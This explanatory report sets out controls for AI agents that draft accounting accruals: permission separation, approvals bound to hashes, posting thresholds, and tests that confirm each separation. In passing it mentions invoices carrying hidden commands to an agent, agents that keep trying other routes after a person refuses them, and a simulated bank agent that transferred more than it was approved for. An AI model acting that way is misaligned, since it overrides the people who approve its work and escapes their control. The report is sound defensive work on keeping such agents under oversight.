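Approvers also need to open the source documents, and they are more likely to do so if it is quick. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but they can also increase over-reliance. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) found that an agent's coherent account of its reasons was a source of misplaced confidence. It seems better to show the invoice or contract clause first and the agent's explanation below it.

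The link should lead to the exact line. Huang and colleagues searched 1,406 pages of three banks' annual reports for the sources of 18 figures. Their search ranked the right page first for 13 figures and in the top three for all 18, but finding the page does not verify the number in the table. The emissions experiment suggests that even the right line may not be enough for rule errors. A specific question would probably help more. For the donor's restricted $15,000, the approver could be required to answer "Who signed the authorisation?" before approving the release.

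There is less evidence on showing approvers the case against a draft. Huang and colleagues propose that a person should lead on questions of judgement and the AI should argue against the conclusion, but they call this an untested hypothesis. The 2022 audit experiment suggests that people may discount an objection because it comes from an AI system. An approver might take the objection more seriously if shown a document that supports it, such as the supplier's notice of quarterly billing, than if told that the model disagrees. Huang and colleagues also say that a model should not set the acceptable range for an estimate and then certify that its own figure falls within it.

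A company can test how well its approvers catch errors by planting known ones among the drafts. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests, with the system blocking each test item before it takes effect. It also suggests tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject. Approval time alone can mislead, as in the emissions experiment, where participants spent about 55 seconds on a figure whether or not they judged it correctly.

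If an approver catches 24 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60 percent, but the true rate could easily be between 45 and 75 percent. The planted errors should also resemble the ones the AI makes, because an approver who finds every swapped digit may still accept a cost recorded on the wrong basis.

Limiting the number of entries per approver makes sense given the fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's test, but that test concerned commands and does not give a safe number for accruals. Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. One group in Yan's experiment set general rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group stopped only about 40 percent of the unwanted actions, and a person had approved most of the rest. The groups differed in other ways, so the lower number of prompts may not be the cause of that result.

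The subject of each decision may matter more. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of its individual prompts. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, but people seem to read plans. An accounting team could similarly approve the list of accruals and the method for each before the agent drafts any entries.

Rejecting a draft should also be easy. Participants in a study by Beck and colleagues marked fewer figures as wrong when they had to supply the right value for each one. A reviewer could instead pick a reason and send the draft back to the preparer. The software should then link any new draft to the rejected one, because agents tend to try another way after a refusal. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent continued with a different approach.

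### The time a second look takes

One objection to careful review is that it uses up the time the AI saved, which is true when the approver prepares the accrual again from scratch. Huang and colleagues accept that the costs of their procedure may exceed its benefits, and that mandatory checks can become a formality.

The cost of catching one more error depends on how many drafts are wrong:

extra time per error caught = extra time per draft ÷ (share of drafts wrong × gain in catch rate)

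Suppose spending five more minutes reviewing each draft raises the share of wrong drafts caught from 60 to 80 percent. If 5 percent of drafts are wrong, catching one more takes 5 ÷ (0.05 × 0.2) = 500 minutes, or more than eight hours. That time is well worth spending to catch a $500,000 error, but clearly not a $50 one. If the AI improves until only 1 percent of drafts are wrong, each additional catch takes almost 42 hours.

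The company should save the full second look for entries where a mistake would be large or hard to notice. The table shows an illustrative month with 200 accruals.

| Type of accrual | Number | Preparing one without AI | Reviewing one AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed contract | 150 | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Some judgement | 40 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Large or disputed | 10 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
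| Total time | 200 | 55 hours | 27.5 hours |

The team saves no time on the ten hardest accruals but still halves its total time, not counting time spent fixing wrong drafts. In three minutes, a reviewer can make a rough estimate and open the contract if software has already checked the arithmetic. The real saving may be larger, because someone would also have had to review entries that people prepared.

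In Choi and Xie's study, heavy users of AI spent about three and a half fewer hours a week on data entry. AI users also spent more time on quality assurance and client communication, so part of the time saved seems to have gone into checking work.

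## How access rights keep the proposer from posting

In April 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a model for protecting records on business computers. They argued that security research had concentrated on secrecy, the military's main concern, while businesses cared more about keeping data correct. Interest in the model led to a workshop that October. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprints the original paper with the workshop's findings.

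In the Clark–Wilson model, only approved procedures may change data that has to stay correct. To change an account balance, a user runs a procedure that records either a complete double entry or nothing. Other procedures verify the data, for instance by balancing the books and reconciling them to outside records.

Clark and Wilson justify this by induction. If a check shows that the ledger is valid today, and every approved procedure turns one valid ledger into another, then the ledger will still be valid after any number of approved procedures. The argument fails if someone can change the ledger in any other way.

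People certify that each procedure is sound, and the computer enforces which users may run it on which data. Certification is complex and prone to error, and people have to repeat it after every program change, so Clark and Wilson wanted the computer to do as much of the work as possible. They also barred anyone who can certify a procedure from running it, so that no one person could write, approve and use the same procedure.

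### The model in a ledger

| Part of the model | In a ledger with an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Protected data | Posted entries, account balances, approval records |
| Unprotected data, which may contain anything | The agent's drafts and the invoices behind them |
| Approved procedure | The program that posts an entry |
| Verification procedure | Reconciling balances with bank and supplier records |
| Permission, linking a user, a procedure and some data | The agent may run "save draft" on draft entries |

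A procedure that takes in unprotected data must either turn it into a valid transaction or reject it, whatever the data contains. This rule suits AI drafts well because the posting program must handle drafts of any quality.

A valid entry can have the wrong amount. If an agent drafts a debit and a credit of $91,000 for a $19,000 accrual, the entry still balances. Clark and Wilson relied on segregation of duties to keep the data consistent with the outside world. Access rights can ensure that a second person decides whether to post the entry, but that person still has to notice that the amount is wrong.

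### Why an instruction is weaker than a permission

Anthropic's accrual skill instructs the agent not to post. Suppose an agent with posting rights ignores that instruction once in 10,000 drafts. If it prepares 200 drafts a month, or 2,400 a year, the chance of at least one unapproved posting in a year is:

1 − 0.9999²⁴⁰⁰ = 21 percent

An agent whose account has no posting right cannot post an entry, provided the company has set the permissions correctly. An instruction not to post may fail more or less often when the model is replaced or an invoice contains a hidden command. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which sets out a method for governing company agents, therefore requires approval gates that hold even if the model obeys such a command. The model proposes an action, and ordinary code outside the model allows it, sends it for approval or denies it. After a denial, the agent may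 not try again through another tool or agent.

A permission is also much easier to test than an instruction. To be 95 percent confident that an agent breaks its instruction less than once in 10,000 drafts, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, and has to start again when the model changes. To test a permission, the tester tries to post through each of the agent's connections to the ledger. The instruction is still worth keeping because it reduces the time the agent wastes on attempts that will fail.

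### Who holds which right

The company can divide the rights among four identities.

| Identity | May read | May write | May not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Ledger, contracts, invoices | Draft entries and evidence packs | Approve, post or change its own settings |
| Approver, a named person | Drafts and evidence packs | Approvals and rejections | Prepare the same entry or change the agent's settings |
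| Posting program | Drafts and approvals | Posted entries | Draft or approve |
| Administrator | Settings and access lists | Permissions, prompts, thresholds, data connections | Draft, approve or post |

The agent needs its own identity. Microsoft (2026) offers one with its own permissions and audit trail, as an alternative to a generic login that several programs share. With a shared login, the agent would get any posting right that another program needs, and the log would not show which of them had acted. Fulmore advises keeping an inventory of what each agent can read and write, with one named person responsible for its output.

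The consultancy Uniqus warns in *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* that an agent that coordinates other agents or tools can initiate, authorise and record transactions and also have custody of the assets, unless the system's design prevents it. A list of user permissions may not reveal this, so a company using such an agent also has to list what each tool can do.

The posting program contains no AI model, and the same input always gives the same result. Before it posts an entry, it checks that:

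- debits equal credits;
- the period is open;
- the accounts exist and accept manual entries;
- someone with authority over the entry, other than its preparer, has approved this exact version;
- nobody has already posted it.

If any check fails, the entry stays out of the ledger.

### Draft, approval and posting in accounting software

SAP's *Managing Document Parking and Workflow*, a training page for the company's accounting software, gives each journal entry one of six statuses.

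| Status | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Initial | The requester has created the entry |
| Submitted | The requester has sent it for approval |
| Waiting | The approver has put it off until a set time |
| Rejected | The approver has refused it, and the requester must edit and resubmit it |
| Failed | The approver has approved it, but an error has stopped the posting |
| Posted | The entry is in the ledger |

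The Failed status exists because approval and posting are separate events. A person can approve an entry that the software then can't post.

SAP's software does not let requesters approve their own requests, even if they belong to the group of approvers. Virginia's state accounting system has the same rule, according to the Cardinal Project's *GL333 Approving and Posting Online Journal Entries*.

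Other products allow exceptions. Oracle's *Journal Entry Approval Overview* describes a NetSuite setting that keeps entries out of the ledger until someone with approval permission approves them, but people with that permission can approve their own entries. Sage Intacct's *Field descriptions* lists a checkbox called "Submitter can approve own entries". When it is on, the software automatically approves anything the approver submits and notifies nobody. If an agent submitted drafts under the approver's login, the software would approve them without anyone reading them.

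So a company that has switched on "approval required" can't assume that two people see each entry.

### Approval of an exact version

A draft can change after someone has read it. In SAP, users can edit a parked document (an entry saved without posting) as often as they like. They can change its amounts, accounts and dates, but not its currency or company code, according to SAP's *Processing Parked Documents*. If the approval record contains only "journal 4471, approved", nobody can tell which version the approver saw.

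Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a remedy for AI workflows in general. When a person approves something, the software stores a hash of it, which is a short code calculated from the content. If a single digit changes, so does the hash. The record also holds a frozen copy of the evidence on the reviewer's screen, the reviewer's identity, the time and the version of the approval policy. One program, the adapter, holds the only credential that can carry out the action. In a ledger, this would be the posting program. It acts only if four conditions hold:

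1. The entry went through the kind of approval that its route requires.
2. The approver decided under the policy version and the set of earlier records that the software fixed at the start.
3. The hash of the entry matches the one in the approval.
4. If the software reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, that was valid for this case, and a new record shows it.

### An amount corrected after approval

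The supplier on the $365,000 maintenance contract provided $31,000 of service in January. The company had booked a $12,000 invoice, so the agent drafted an accrual of $19,000. If a colleague books another January invoice, for $4,000, after the controller approves the accrual, the correct amount becomes $15,000.

| Time | Event | Amount in draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent saves version 1 | $19,000 | No approval yet |
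| 10:00 | The controller approves version 1 | $19,000 | Ready for the noon posting run |
| 11:00 | A colleague books the $4,000 invoice, and the agent saves version 2 | $15,000 | The approval no longer matches |
| 12:00 | The posting program runs | $15,000 | It rejects the entry and returns it to the controller |
| 13:00 | The controller opens the new invoice and approves version 2 | $15,000 | The program posts the entry |

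If the approval had been tied to the journal number, the noon run would have posted $15,000 under an approval for $19,000. The correction was right, but the program would also have posted a mistaken $150,000.

If nobody updates the draft, version 1 still matches its approval, but the evidence behind it is out of date. To catch this, the posting program has to check the evidence as well as the entry. It can repeat the ledger query behind "already booked", get $16,000 instead of $12,000, and return the draft. It can also recalculate the hash of each cited document.

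The controller could instead correct the amount while reviewing the draft. The *Guarded Commits* design allows this and records hashes of the original, the change and the result. In accounting, though, the controller would have prepared the new amount, so someone else should approve it. Sending the draft back to the preparer avoids the problem. Microsoft's *More control over general journal approvals* describes how a manager using the company's Business Central software can fix a wrong account in a batch or return the batch.

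Software also differs in how it treats later changes. That page describes journal lines that nobody can change once they have been sent for approval. A Microsoft support note describes a Business Central workflow in which people can still change the lines but then can't post them. Either method prevents anyone from posting an altered entry under the old approval. In NetSuite, someone with the right level of approval permission can edit an approved journal, so the agent should never have that permission.

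If 20 of 200 monthly accruals change after approval and each second look takes three minutes, repeat approvals take an hour a month. A company can reduce this time by leaving the memo's layout out of the hash. It should not leave out the amount, accounts, period, reversal date or cited documents, because any field outside the hash can change after approval without a second look.

### Test results for the design

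Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of the design on 271,035 recorded decisions from code review, translation and writing assistance. They also built 999 artificial workflows, some with a missing, wrong or incomplete approval step. The program accepted every sound workflow and rejected every faulty one. Replaying the records reproduced the stored hash in all 252,386 cases that had content to check.

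These results show that the checks work as designed, but only on data from outside accounting. The researchers did not compare the design with an approval system in live use, and the public data contained no proof of the reviewers' credentials. A matching hash also does not show that the approver was right, so if the controller approves a wrong amount, the program will post it.

The experiments are more informative about skipping reviews. For translations, the researchers first reused earlier decisions only when the new case matched exactly. They then added a rule that skipped review of short passages that seemed low-risk. The rule raised the share of skipped reviews from 16.8 to 25 percent, but in about 63 percent of the extra cases the translator had edited the text or otherwise departed from the rule's decision. The records let the researchers trace these disagreements to that rule. A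 company could similarly find every entry that a faulty approval rule had let through, if it records which rule approved each entry. It would still have to decide separately whether software should post any entries below some limit on its own.

### Who may change the agent's settings

A person who can change an agent's prompt can change hundreds of drafts without editing them individually. If a controller changes the accrual instructions to use a three-month average instead of the contract price, and then approves the resulting drafts, nobody independent has reviewed the method. COSO treats prompts, thresholds and data connections as controlled settings that need version histories, approval of changes and a way to restore the earlier version. It also says that reviewers should not configure the system, which resembles Clark and Wilson's rule that people who certify a procedure may not run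 it.

Data connections are easy to overlook. If someone points the agent at a different invoice folder, every draft may change while the prompt stays the same.

In Business Central, each agent has a record of who may configure it. Microsoft notes that users with the broad SUPER permission set can configure all agents. A company that checks only the agents' records would miss these users, so it should also check that no approver has SUPER.

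### An agent that borrows its user's rights

According to Microsoft, an agent can get access on behalf of a user, as an application, or with its own user identity. An agent that acts on behalf of a controller may be able to do whatever the controller can, including posting.

Business Central limits this by giving a task only the rights that both parties have:

task's rights = user's rights ∩ agent's rights

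In Microsoft's example, the user has permission to post sales orders but the agent doesn't, so the task can't post them. This protects the ledger only if administrators don't give the agent itself permission to post.

The user in the formula can also change during a task. If the agent asks for help, the task continues with the permissions of whoever answers. If a junior accountant starts the task and a controller answers, a test with only the junior's rights would be incomplete.

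### One person on both sides of the agent

Suppose a controller tells an agent to accrue $78,000 for a consulting project, and then approves the draft. The software records the agent as requester and the controller as approver, so a rule against requesters approving their own entries does not block the approval, even though only one person made the decision.

The entry should therefore name the person who started the task, and the software should prevent that person from approving the entry. For a scheduled run, that person is whoever wrote or last changed the standing instruction. A team of two accountants can still comply if each instructs the agent for half the suppliers and approves the drafts for the other half.

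The problem is harder to detect when the work crosses several systems. A manager might instruct an agent in the purchasing system and approve another agent's entry in the ledger without creating a conflict within either system. In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, PwC asks companies whether they check segregation of duties across the whole transaction or only for each identity within each system.

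### How a tester confirms each separation

A tester should work in a copy of the ledger with the same settings as the real one.

| Separation | What to inspect | What to try | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't post or approve | The agent's roles and the rights of its tools | Post and approve through each tool | Refusal every time and no change in balances |
| Someone else approves | Settings for self-approval, substitutes and delegates | Have the preparer, the submitter and the person who instructed the agent each try to approve | Refusal for all of them |
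| Approval covers one version | The fields and documents in the hash | After approval, change the amount, account, period and a cited document, one at a time | No posting until someone approves again |
| The posting program makes its checks | Its list of checks | Submit an unbalanced entry, one for a closed period, one with an invalid account and one without approval; submit a posted entry again | Rejection with the right reason |
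| Approvers can't configure | People who can change prompts, thresholds or connections, compared with the approvers | Have an approver edit a prompt and an administrator approve an entry | Refusal for both |
| The agent can't borrow posting rights | Its form of access and its own permissions | Start a task as someone who can post, then have an approver answer a request for help | The agent still can't post |

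The tester should also submit a correct entry with a proper approval and confirm that it posts. Without that test, a system that rejects every entry would pass.

Reading the settings is not enough to confirm that a journal's creator cannot approve it. Oracle's *Prevent Creator Of Journal From Approving The Journal* (2024) describes a case in the company's Fusion ledger in which one user created a journal, a second submitted it, and the first could then approve it, although the customer had configured the software to prevent that.

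The tests have to cover every way an entry can be posted. According to Sage Intacct's *Journal entry approval overview*, an entry that a user submits is posted once an approver accepts it. But Sage Intacct automatically posts transactions to a journal from subledgers, the detailed records behind ledger accounts. The tester should confirm that the agent can't create subledger transactions, or that the subledger has its own approval step.

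*Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends two tests of the approval step that software can repeat after each update. The first checks that the agent's run stops and saves its state before anything changes. The second resumes the run with a simulated approval and then a simulated rejection, and checks that each leads to the right result.

A person has to judge whether the approver can do the job properly. BDO's *Reviewing AI in Finance Processes* suggests asking what the reviewer can see, whether anyone can change the data, and whether the review is more than a sign-off. The tester can sit with an approver for a few entries and compare the evidence on the screen with the copy in the approval record.

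Tests in a copy of the system show how the controls work on the day of the test. To find out whether they worked all year, the tester can match every posted manual entry with an earlier approval that has the same hash and came from someone who neither prepared the entry nor instructed the agent. If 2,388 of 2,400 entries match, someone has to explain the other 12, even if their amounts are correct.

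## When entries may be posted without a person's approval

On 1 December 2026, SAP's Japanese subsidiary demonstrated a month-end close for 14 European companies in one group. According to Mynavi News' *SAP、基幹業務向けAIエージェントを国内提供開始 月次決算業務はどう変わる？* (2026), the user asked Joule, SAP's AI assistant, to reconcile the balances between the companies every morning. The user set a €10,000 threshold to separate what the agents could clear by themselves from what needed a person's decision. Clearing means marking offsetting items as settled.

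Joule looked up the accounting calendar, asked the user to confirm details such as the approver, and drafted a job. The job barred the agents from posting to closed periods, changing exchange rates or editing master data (shared records such as those for suppliers and accounts). Once the user had checked and activated the job, the agents would run on schedule until someone paused or stopped them. Nobody would individually approve items below €10,000, since the user had already approved the job.

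### What SAP and Microsoft say about their agents

SAP's product page *Financial Closing Assistant* lists "posting accruals" and "posting journal entries" among the assistant's tasks and says that users control the agents' level of engagement. Taylor (2026) reports in *SAP Showcases the Autonomous Enterprise in Action* that SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, told customers in October that they could keep human approval where risk is high and automate more of their routine work.

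SAP seems to be marketing its accruals agent before releasing it. SAP's *Accounting Accruals Agent* describes an agent that drafts a list of entries and gives it to accountants "for review and confirmation". An undated support note, SAP's *Accounting Accruals Agent is still in development*, says that beta testing has ended but gives no release date. The trade publication SAPinsider reported in the summer of 2026 that SAP community materials pointed to early 2027, and warned buyers not to treat product pages as proof of what they can deploy. ERP Today's *SAP’s Autonomous Finance Push Turns CFO Attention to Governance* reports that SAP scheduled its Governance Assistant after its closing tools, so finance teams may have to judge the agents without it.

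Microsoft describes an Automated Journal Entry Posting Agent in its finance department. The agent connects journal-entry tools to SAP, enforces controls and eliminates duplicate work. Microsoft doesn't mention human oversight of this agent, though it does for another system, which turns written procedures into plans that software can carry out. A person might still approve each entry before the agent posts it.

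*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026), written by three SAP employees, lists 200 company agents, including one that prepares accruals and one meant for "zero-touch" journal entries. The researchers tested how well other AI systems coordinated simulated versions of these agents. With fewer than ten agents, the systems' answers to simple requests were 91 to 96 percent complete. With 200, they were 36 to 54 percent complete, though the requests also differed. The researchers say their results do not establish that such systems are ready for production.

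### Fixed rules and model judgement

Companies were posting accruals automatically long before they had AI agents. SAP's training page *Accruals Management* describes a program called the Accrual Engine. An accountant enters the total cost of a contract, its start and end dates, and a method for dividing the cost between periods. The engine looks up what the ledger already contains, calculates each period's amount and posts it. SAP says reviewing these amounts every period is "usually not required".

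For a €6,000 insurance contract spread evenly over a year, the engine would post €500 a month. The accountant made the only judgement when entering the contract, and anyone can check the rule by doing the division. An AI agent that reads the contract each month and works out the accrual makes a new judgement every time.

Klein said that language models give only the most likely answer, whereas SAP's agents work inside application workflows that follow fixed rules and leave the same audit trail as the applications. The fixed rules make the posting step predictable, but the amount can still be wrong. If the model misreads the contract's value as €60,000, the workflow will post €5,000 a month.

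A company can get much of the time saving without authorizing a model to post entries. The agent reads the contract and drafts the set-up, a person approves it, and the fixed program posts the monthly entries. The $365,000 maintenance contract would then need one approval a year instead of twelve, plus another whenever the terms change. COSO advises companies to ask whether simpler automation would do the job before they use generative AI.

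### COSO's auto-posting example

COSO's reconciliation agent posts an item only if the confidence score is above a validated threshold and there is no policy exception. The table applies these tests to three illustrative items, with a threshold of 0.99.

| Item | Confidence | Policy exception | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment and invoice agree on supplier, amount and reference | 0.997 | None | The agent posts it |
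| Amounts agree, but the payment has no reference | 0.93 | None | It goes to the review queue |
| All details agree, but the period is closed | 0.999 | Closed period | It goes to the review queue |

COSO says each item in the queue should come with enough context for a person to decide. For the payment without a reference, the reviewer would need to see both records, any other invoices for the same amount, and the reason the agent was unsure. If the reviewer overrides the agent, the reason for the override is kept with the transaction.

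Changing the threshold requires recorded evidence for the change and approval from several people. Afterwards, staff sample the postings and monitor the model's behaviour for changes. COSO also wants people to periodically redo some reconciliations by hand and track how often they reverse or override the agent's work.

These precautions are useful because the model can change even if nobody changes the threshold. In one COSO case, a supplier's update to text-recognition software made a legal team's contract extraction worse. A quarterly check revealed the problem, and the team restored the earlier version within 24 hours. An accounting agent that posted without approval would need more frequent checks, because up to three months of bad entries could reach the ledger between quarterly ones.

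### Validating a confidence score

A model can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, as happened in Sánchez's test, so a company has to compare the scores with correct answers before it relies on a threshold.

Accountants first work out the correct match, if any, for each of a set of past items without seeing the agent's answers. The set has to include items with no correct match, because the agent should leave those unmatched. The company then runs the agent on the same items, groups its answers by score and counts the errors in each group. Here is an illustrative result for 10,000 items.

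| Confidence | Items | Wrong | Error rate in this band | Error rate for this band and all higher ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 6,000 | 6 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 2,000 | 20 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 0.8% |
| Below 0.90 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 2.8% |

If the company can tolerate one wrong match in 500, it can set the threshold at 0.99. Six errors in 6,000 is a rate of 0.1 percent, and the true rate could plausibly be twice that. The company should confirm the result on items from other months, since a threshold tends to look better on the data used to choose it.

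The overall error rate can be low even when one group of items has a high rate. Suppose 100 of the 6,000 items involve new suppliers, and five of the six errors are among them. The error rate for new suppliers is then 5 percent, against less than 0.02 percent for the rest. The company could make "new supplier" a policy exception and send those items to a person whatever their score. It should also repeat the validation when the model, its instructions or its data sources change.

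### The case for posting below a limit

The best argument for automatic posting is that approving each entry takes a lot of time and often catches very few errors. Suppose a company has 5,000 routine entries a month and one in 1,000 is wrong. Reviewing them all at three minutes each takes 250 hours. An approver who catches 60 percent of errors will stop three of the five, or about one for every 83 hours of review. In the same time, the approver could spend half an hour on each of 500 entries that need judgement. The approver might also do better work, since people seem to catch less after many similar requests.

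Supporters can also point to the Accrual Engine. If a company lets software that follows fixed rules post rent every month without approval, it seems inconsistent to require approval for an equally simple entry because an AI agent prepared it. This argument is convincing only if the company has tested the agent to a similar standard. If a fixed rule works correctly in one month's test, that is good evidence it will work the next month, but a model may treat the same contract differently in June and July.

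Most wrong entries are also reversible. SAP's software lets accountants reverse one entry or many at once, and it marks the Accrual Engine's postings with a code so that people can find them. An AI agent's postings should have their own code for the same reason. Each should also be a separate entry where possible, because one SAP journal entry can contain accruals for several contracts, and reversing the whole entry would reverse the correct accruals too.

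Reversing an entry works well when someone finds the error before the company publishes its statements. It can't undo decisions that investors or lenders have already made using a wrong figure, and it helps much less once money has left the company. Taylor reports that in October 2026 SAP announced a service that can pay suppliers automatically once an invoice is approved. An agent allowed to approve invoices in such a system could cause a payment, so a limit that is reasonable for a journal entry may be too loose for approving invoices.

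### The case against

An agent can make the same mistake in every similar entry before people notice. SAP's *From Static Planning to Continuous Enterprise Planning* (2026) warns that with more automation "errors can scale just as quickly" as decisions. Fixed rules also repeat errors, but a person can read a rule and find the fault.

Limits also tend to loosen, which COSO calls "threshold creep". Amount limits rise and confidence thresholds fall, so more entries are posted without review. In the validation example, lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 halves the review queue from 4,000 items to 2,000, and the error rate for automatic postings is still only 0.3 percent. Lowering it to 0.90 halves the queue again, and the error rate is still under 1 percent. But the two changes together raise the number of wrong postings from 6 to 76. People deciding on a change should therefore look at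 the error rate of the items it would add to automatic posting, which is 1 percent for the first step and 5 percent for the second.

The pressure to loosen a limit is greatest when the review queue delays the close. In another COSO example, an incorrect currency conversion setting caused the agent to send many good matches for review, which delayed the close by two days. The company fixed the conversion and began checking rates every morning, but a team in a hurry might have lowered the threshold instead. A lack of complaints about automatic postings is poor evidence for lowering the threshold, because hardly anyone has reviewed them.

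The objection is strongest for estimates, because a company can't look up the correct answer when it posts them. It can usually check whether a payment matches an invoice by comparing two bank records, but it learns the right figure for an ordinary accrual only when the invoice arrives some weeks later. For the half-finished consulting project, it has to wait until the project ends, and a lawsuit can take years. By then the company may have replaced the model whose confidence score it was trying to validate. Even the outcome may not show whether the estimate was reasonable, since a reasonable estimate in June can turn out wrong because of something that happens in September.

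Published tests give no reason to waive approval here, given how poorly leading agents did on accruals.

### The same $40 error 5,000 times

Suppose an agent posts 5,000 entries and each is wrong by $40. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, they mostly cancel out. The typical size of the total, measured by its standard deviation, is:

$40 × √5,000 ≈ $2,800

If every entry is $40 too low, nothing cancels:

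$40 × 5,000 = $200,000

For a company with materiality of $150,000, the first total is trivial and the second is a material misstatement. A reviewer looking at any one entry would see a $40 error in both cases.

Even a slight imbalance between errors that are too low and errors that are too high can greatly increase the net error. If 55 percent are too low and 45 percent too high, the expected total is $20,000 too low, about seven times the typical net error when the two are balanced.

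One missing piece of data can cause a repeated error. COSO describes a team that used generative AI to combine shipping data from several carriers. One carrier changed its data format, and the fuel surcharge disappeared from the cost reports. If the surcharge were $40 a delivery, an agent using that data would under-accrue every delivery by $40.

Sampling can catch this kind of error quickly because every affected entry contains it, but only if reviewers record the size and direction of each difference. COSO suggests tracking the percentage of automatic postings within tolerance. With a $50 tolerance, that figure is 100 percent for both the harmless errors and the $200,000 misstatement. If all 25 entries in a sample differed in the same direction, that would be a clear warning, even if each difference were too small to correct.

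### Why the total needs its own limit

A limit per entry does not restrict how much an agent can post in total. The 14 companies in SAP's demonstration form 91 pairs. If each pair had one item just under €10,000 every morning, the agents could clear about €910,000 a day, or some €19 million in a month of 21 working days, without a person's approval. The €10,000 limit would not ensure that those items were right, though most might be.

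A company can set a limit on the total from the amount of error it is willing to risk:

limit on the total = tolerable error ÷ highest plausible error rate by value

Suppose the company with $150,000 of materiality will tolerate $50,000 of error a month from automatic postings, and its tests suggest that errors will not exceed 2 percent of the value posted. It can then post up to $50,000 ÷ 0.02 = $2.5 million a month automatically. Once it reaches that limit, a person must approve every further entry that month.

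The tests can understate the error rate. If the 5,000 entries average $1,000 each and the error averages $40 per entry, the rate is 4 percent, twice what was assumed. The limit would then stop automatic posting after 2,500 entries, when the total error had reached $100,000. That is more than the company wanted but still below materiality. Sampling after every 500 entries could stop automatic posting when the total error reached $20,000.

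The total should use the absolute amounts of entries, so that debits and credits to the same account don't offset each other. The company also needs smaller totals for each supplier and account. Otherwise someone could split an €18,000 item into two of €9,000, and each would fall below a €10,000 limit.

All agents' postings have to count towards the same total. Dhanyamraju and colleagues recommend that a specialist finance agent enforce posting thresholds, because the coordinating agent may lack information about the accounting policy. But their catalogue has separate agents for accruals, journal entries, ledger clearing and intercompany matching. If each of the four had its own $2.5 million limit, together they could post $10 million. Keeping the total in the posting program, outside any model's control, is safer. In *Bank-World* (2026), an agent in a simulated bank was approved to transfer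 $43,650 but transferred $51,800 while its request for the larger amount was still pending.

An upper limit will not reveal an entry that the agent failed to make, such as the accrual COSO's team lost when a supplier changed its billing. The company still needs variance checks on each supplier to catch such omissions.

### Which entries can go through

Automatic posting is easiest to justify for entries that have a fixed amount or can be checked quickly and independently, and hardest to justify for estimates.

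| Type of entry | Can it post without its own approval? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Rent, insurance or maintenance under a fixed contract | Yes, by a fixed rule | A person approves the set-up and every change to it |
| Bank and intercompany matches with both records available | Yes, by an AI agent | Validated threshold, no policy exception, limits per entry and in total, regular samples |
| Small recurring accruals that vary, such as electricity | Perhaps, after a trial | Many past invoices to compare with, a low total limit, and a check when each invoice arrives |
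| Part-finished projects, legal claims and write-downs | No | A person decides on the method and the amount |
| Entries to closed periods or rarely used accounts | No | A person approves each one, however small |

Electricity is the hardest of these to classify. The amount is an estimate, but the bill comes within weeks and the company may have years of earlier ones. The agent could draft the accruals for several months while a person still approved them, and the company could compare each draft with the bill. If the differences are small and fall on both sides of zero, automatic posting under a low total limit is reasonable. If the drafts are consistently 3 percent too low, the company should correct the method before allowing automatic posting, even if no single month's error would matter.

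## What auditors need before relying on AI-assisted controls and estimates

Suppose the AI agent estimates the cost to accrue for the half-finished consulting project at $78,000 to $120,000. The controller books $100,000, and an invoice in the new year shows that the unbilled work was worth $95,000. An error of $5,000 is small for an estimate like this. But if the controller approved the entry after reading only the agent's summary, the control failed, because the same review could have let through an accrual of $190,000.

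Auditors therefore ask separately whether the amount is right and whether the control worked.

| | Controller checked the contract and timesheets | Controller read only the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Later invoice shows $95,000 | Amount close, control worked | Amount close, control failed |
| Later invoice shows $160,000 | Amount wrong, but the control may have worked | Amount wrong, control failed |

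In the lower left case, the consulting firm might discover in February that it never recorded a month of one consultant's hours. A careful controller could not have known that in December.

Auditors can do less testing of individual amounts if they have tested a control and found that it works. With AI-assisted estimates, they now have to consider both whether the controls work and whether the amounts are right. NewsBreak's *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* summarises a BDO survey, which found that companies now use AI in the estimates that external auditors review, and that their documentation lags behind their confidence in it.

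### Relying on the AI or checking its work

COSO's February 2026 guidance treats AI outputs as claims that need evidence, and calls for more human checking where an error would do more harm, spread faster or be harder to detect. Under its definition, management relies on AI when AI output is part of the evidence management depends on to show that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works. Both of COSO's examples involve matching journal entries to supporting documents.

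| | Reliance | No reliance |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Matches entries to documents | Suggests matches |
| The person | Approves the posting using only the AI output | Repeats the match for all or a sample of the entries and documents the review |

The controller was relying on the AI because they read only the summary. If they had opened the contract, added up the hours and worked out an amount, they would not have been relying on it, even with the same draft on the screen.

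COSO does not forbid reliance, but a company that relies on AI has to meet the usual standard of evidence for financial reporting controls. It should keep:

- the prompt, the configuration and the model version;
- the reasons for its choice of sample, and a record of how staff resolved exceptions;
- enough other evidence to show that the control was well designed and operated.

Without reliance, the evidence can be lighter.

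Sampling makes the distinction less clear than the two examples suggest. Suppose the system matches 200 entries, and an accountant repeats 25 randomly chosen matches and finds no errors. At 95 percent confidence, about 20 of the 200 matches could still be wrong. COSO would call this non-reliance, but management's conclusion about the 175 unchecked entries still depends largely on the AI, so a cautious company would keep the full records anyway.

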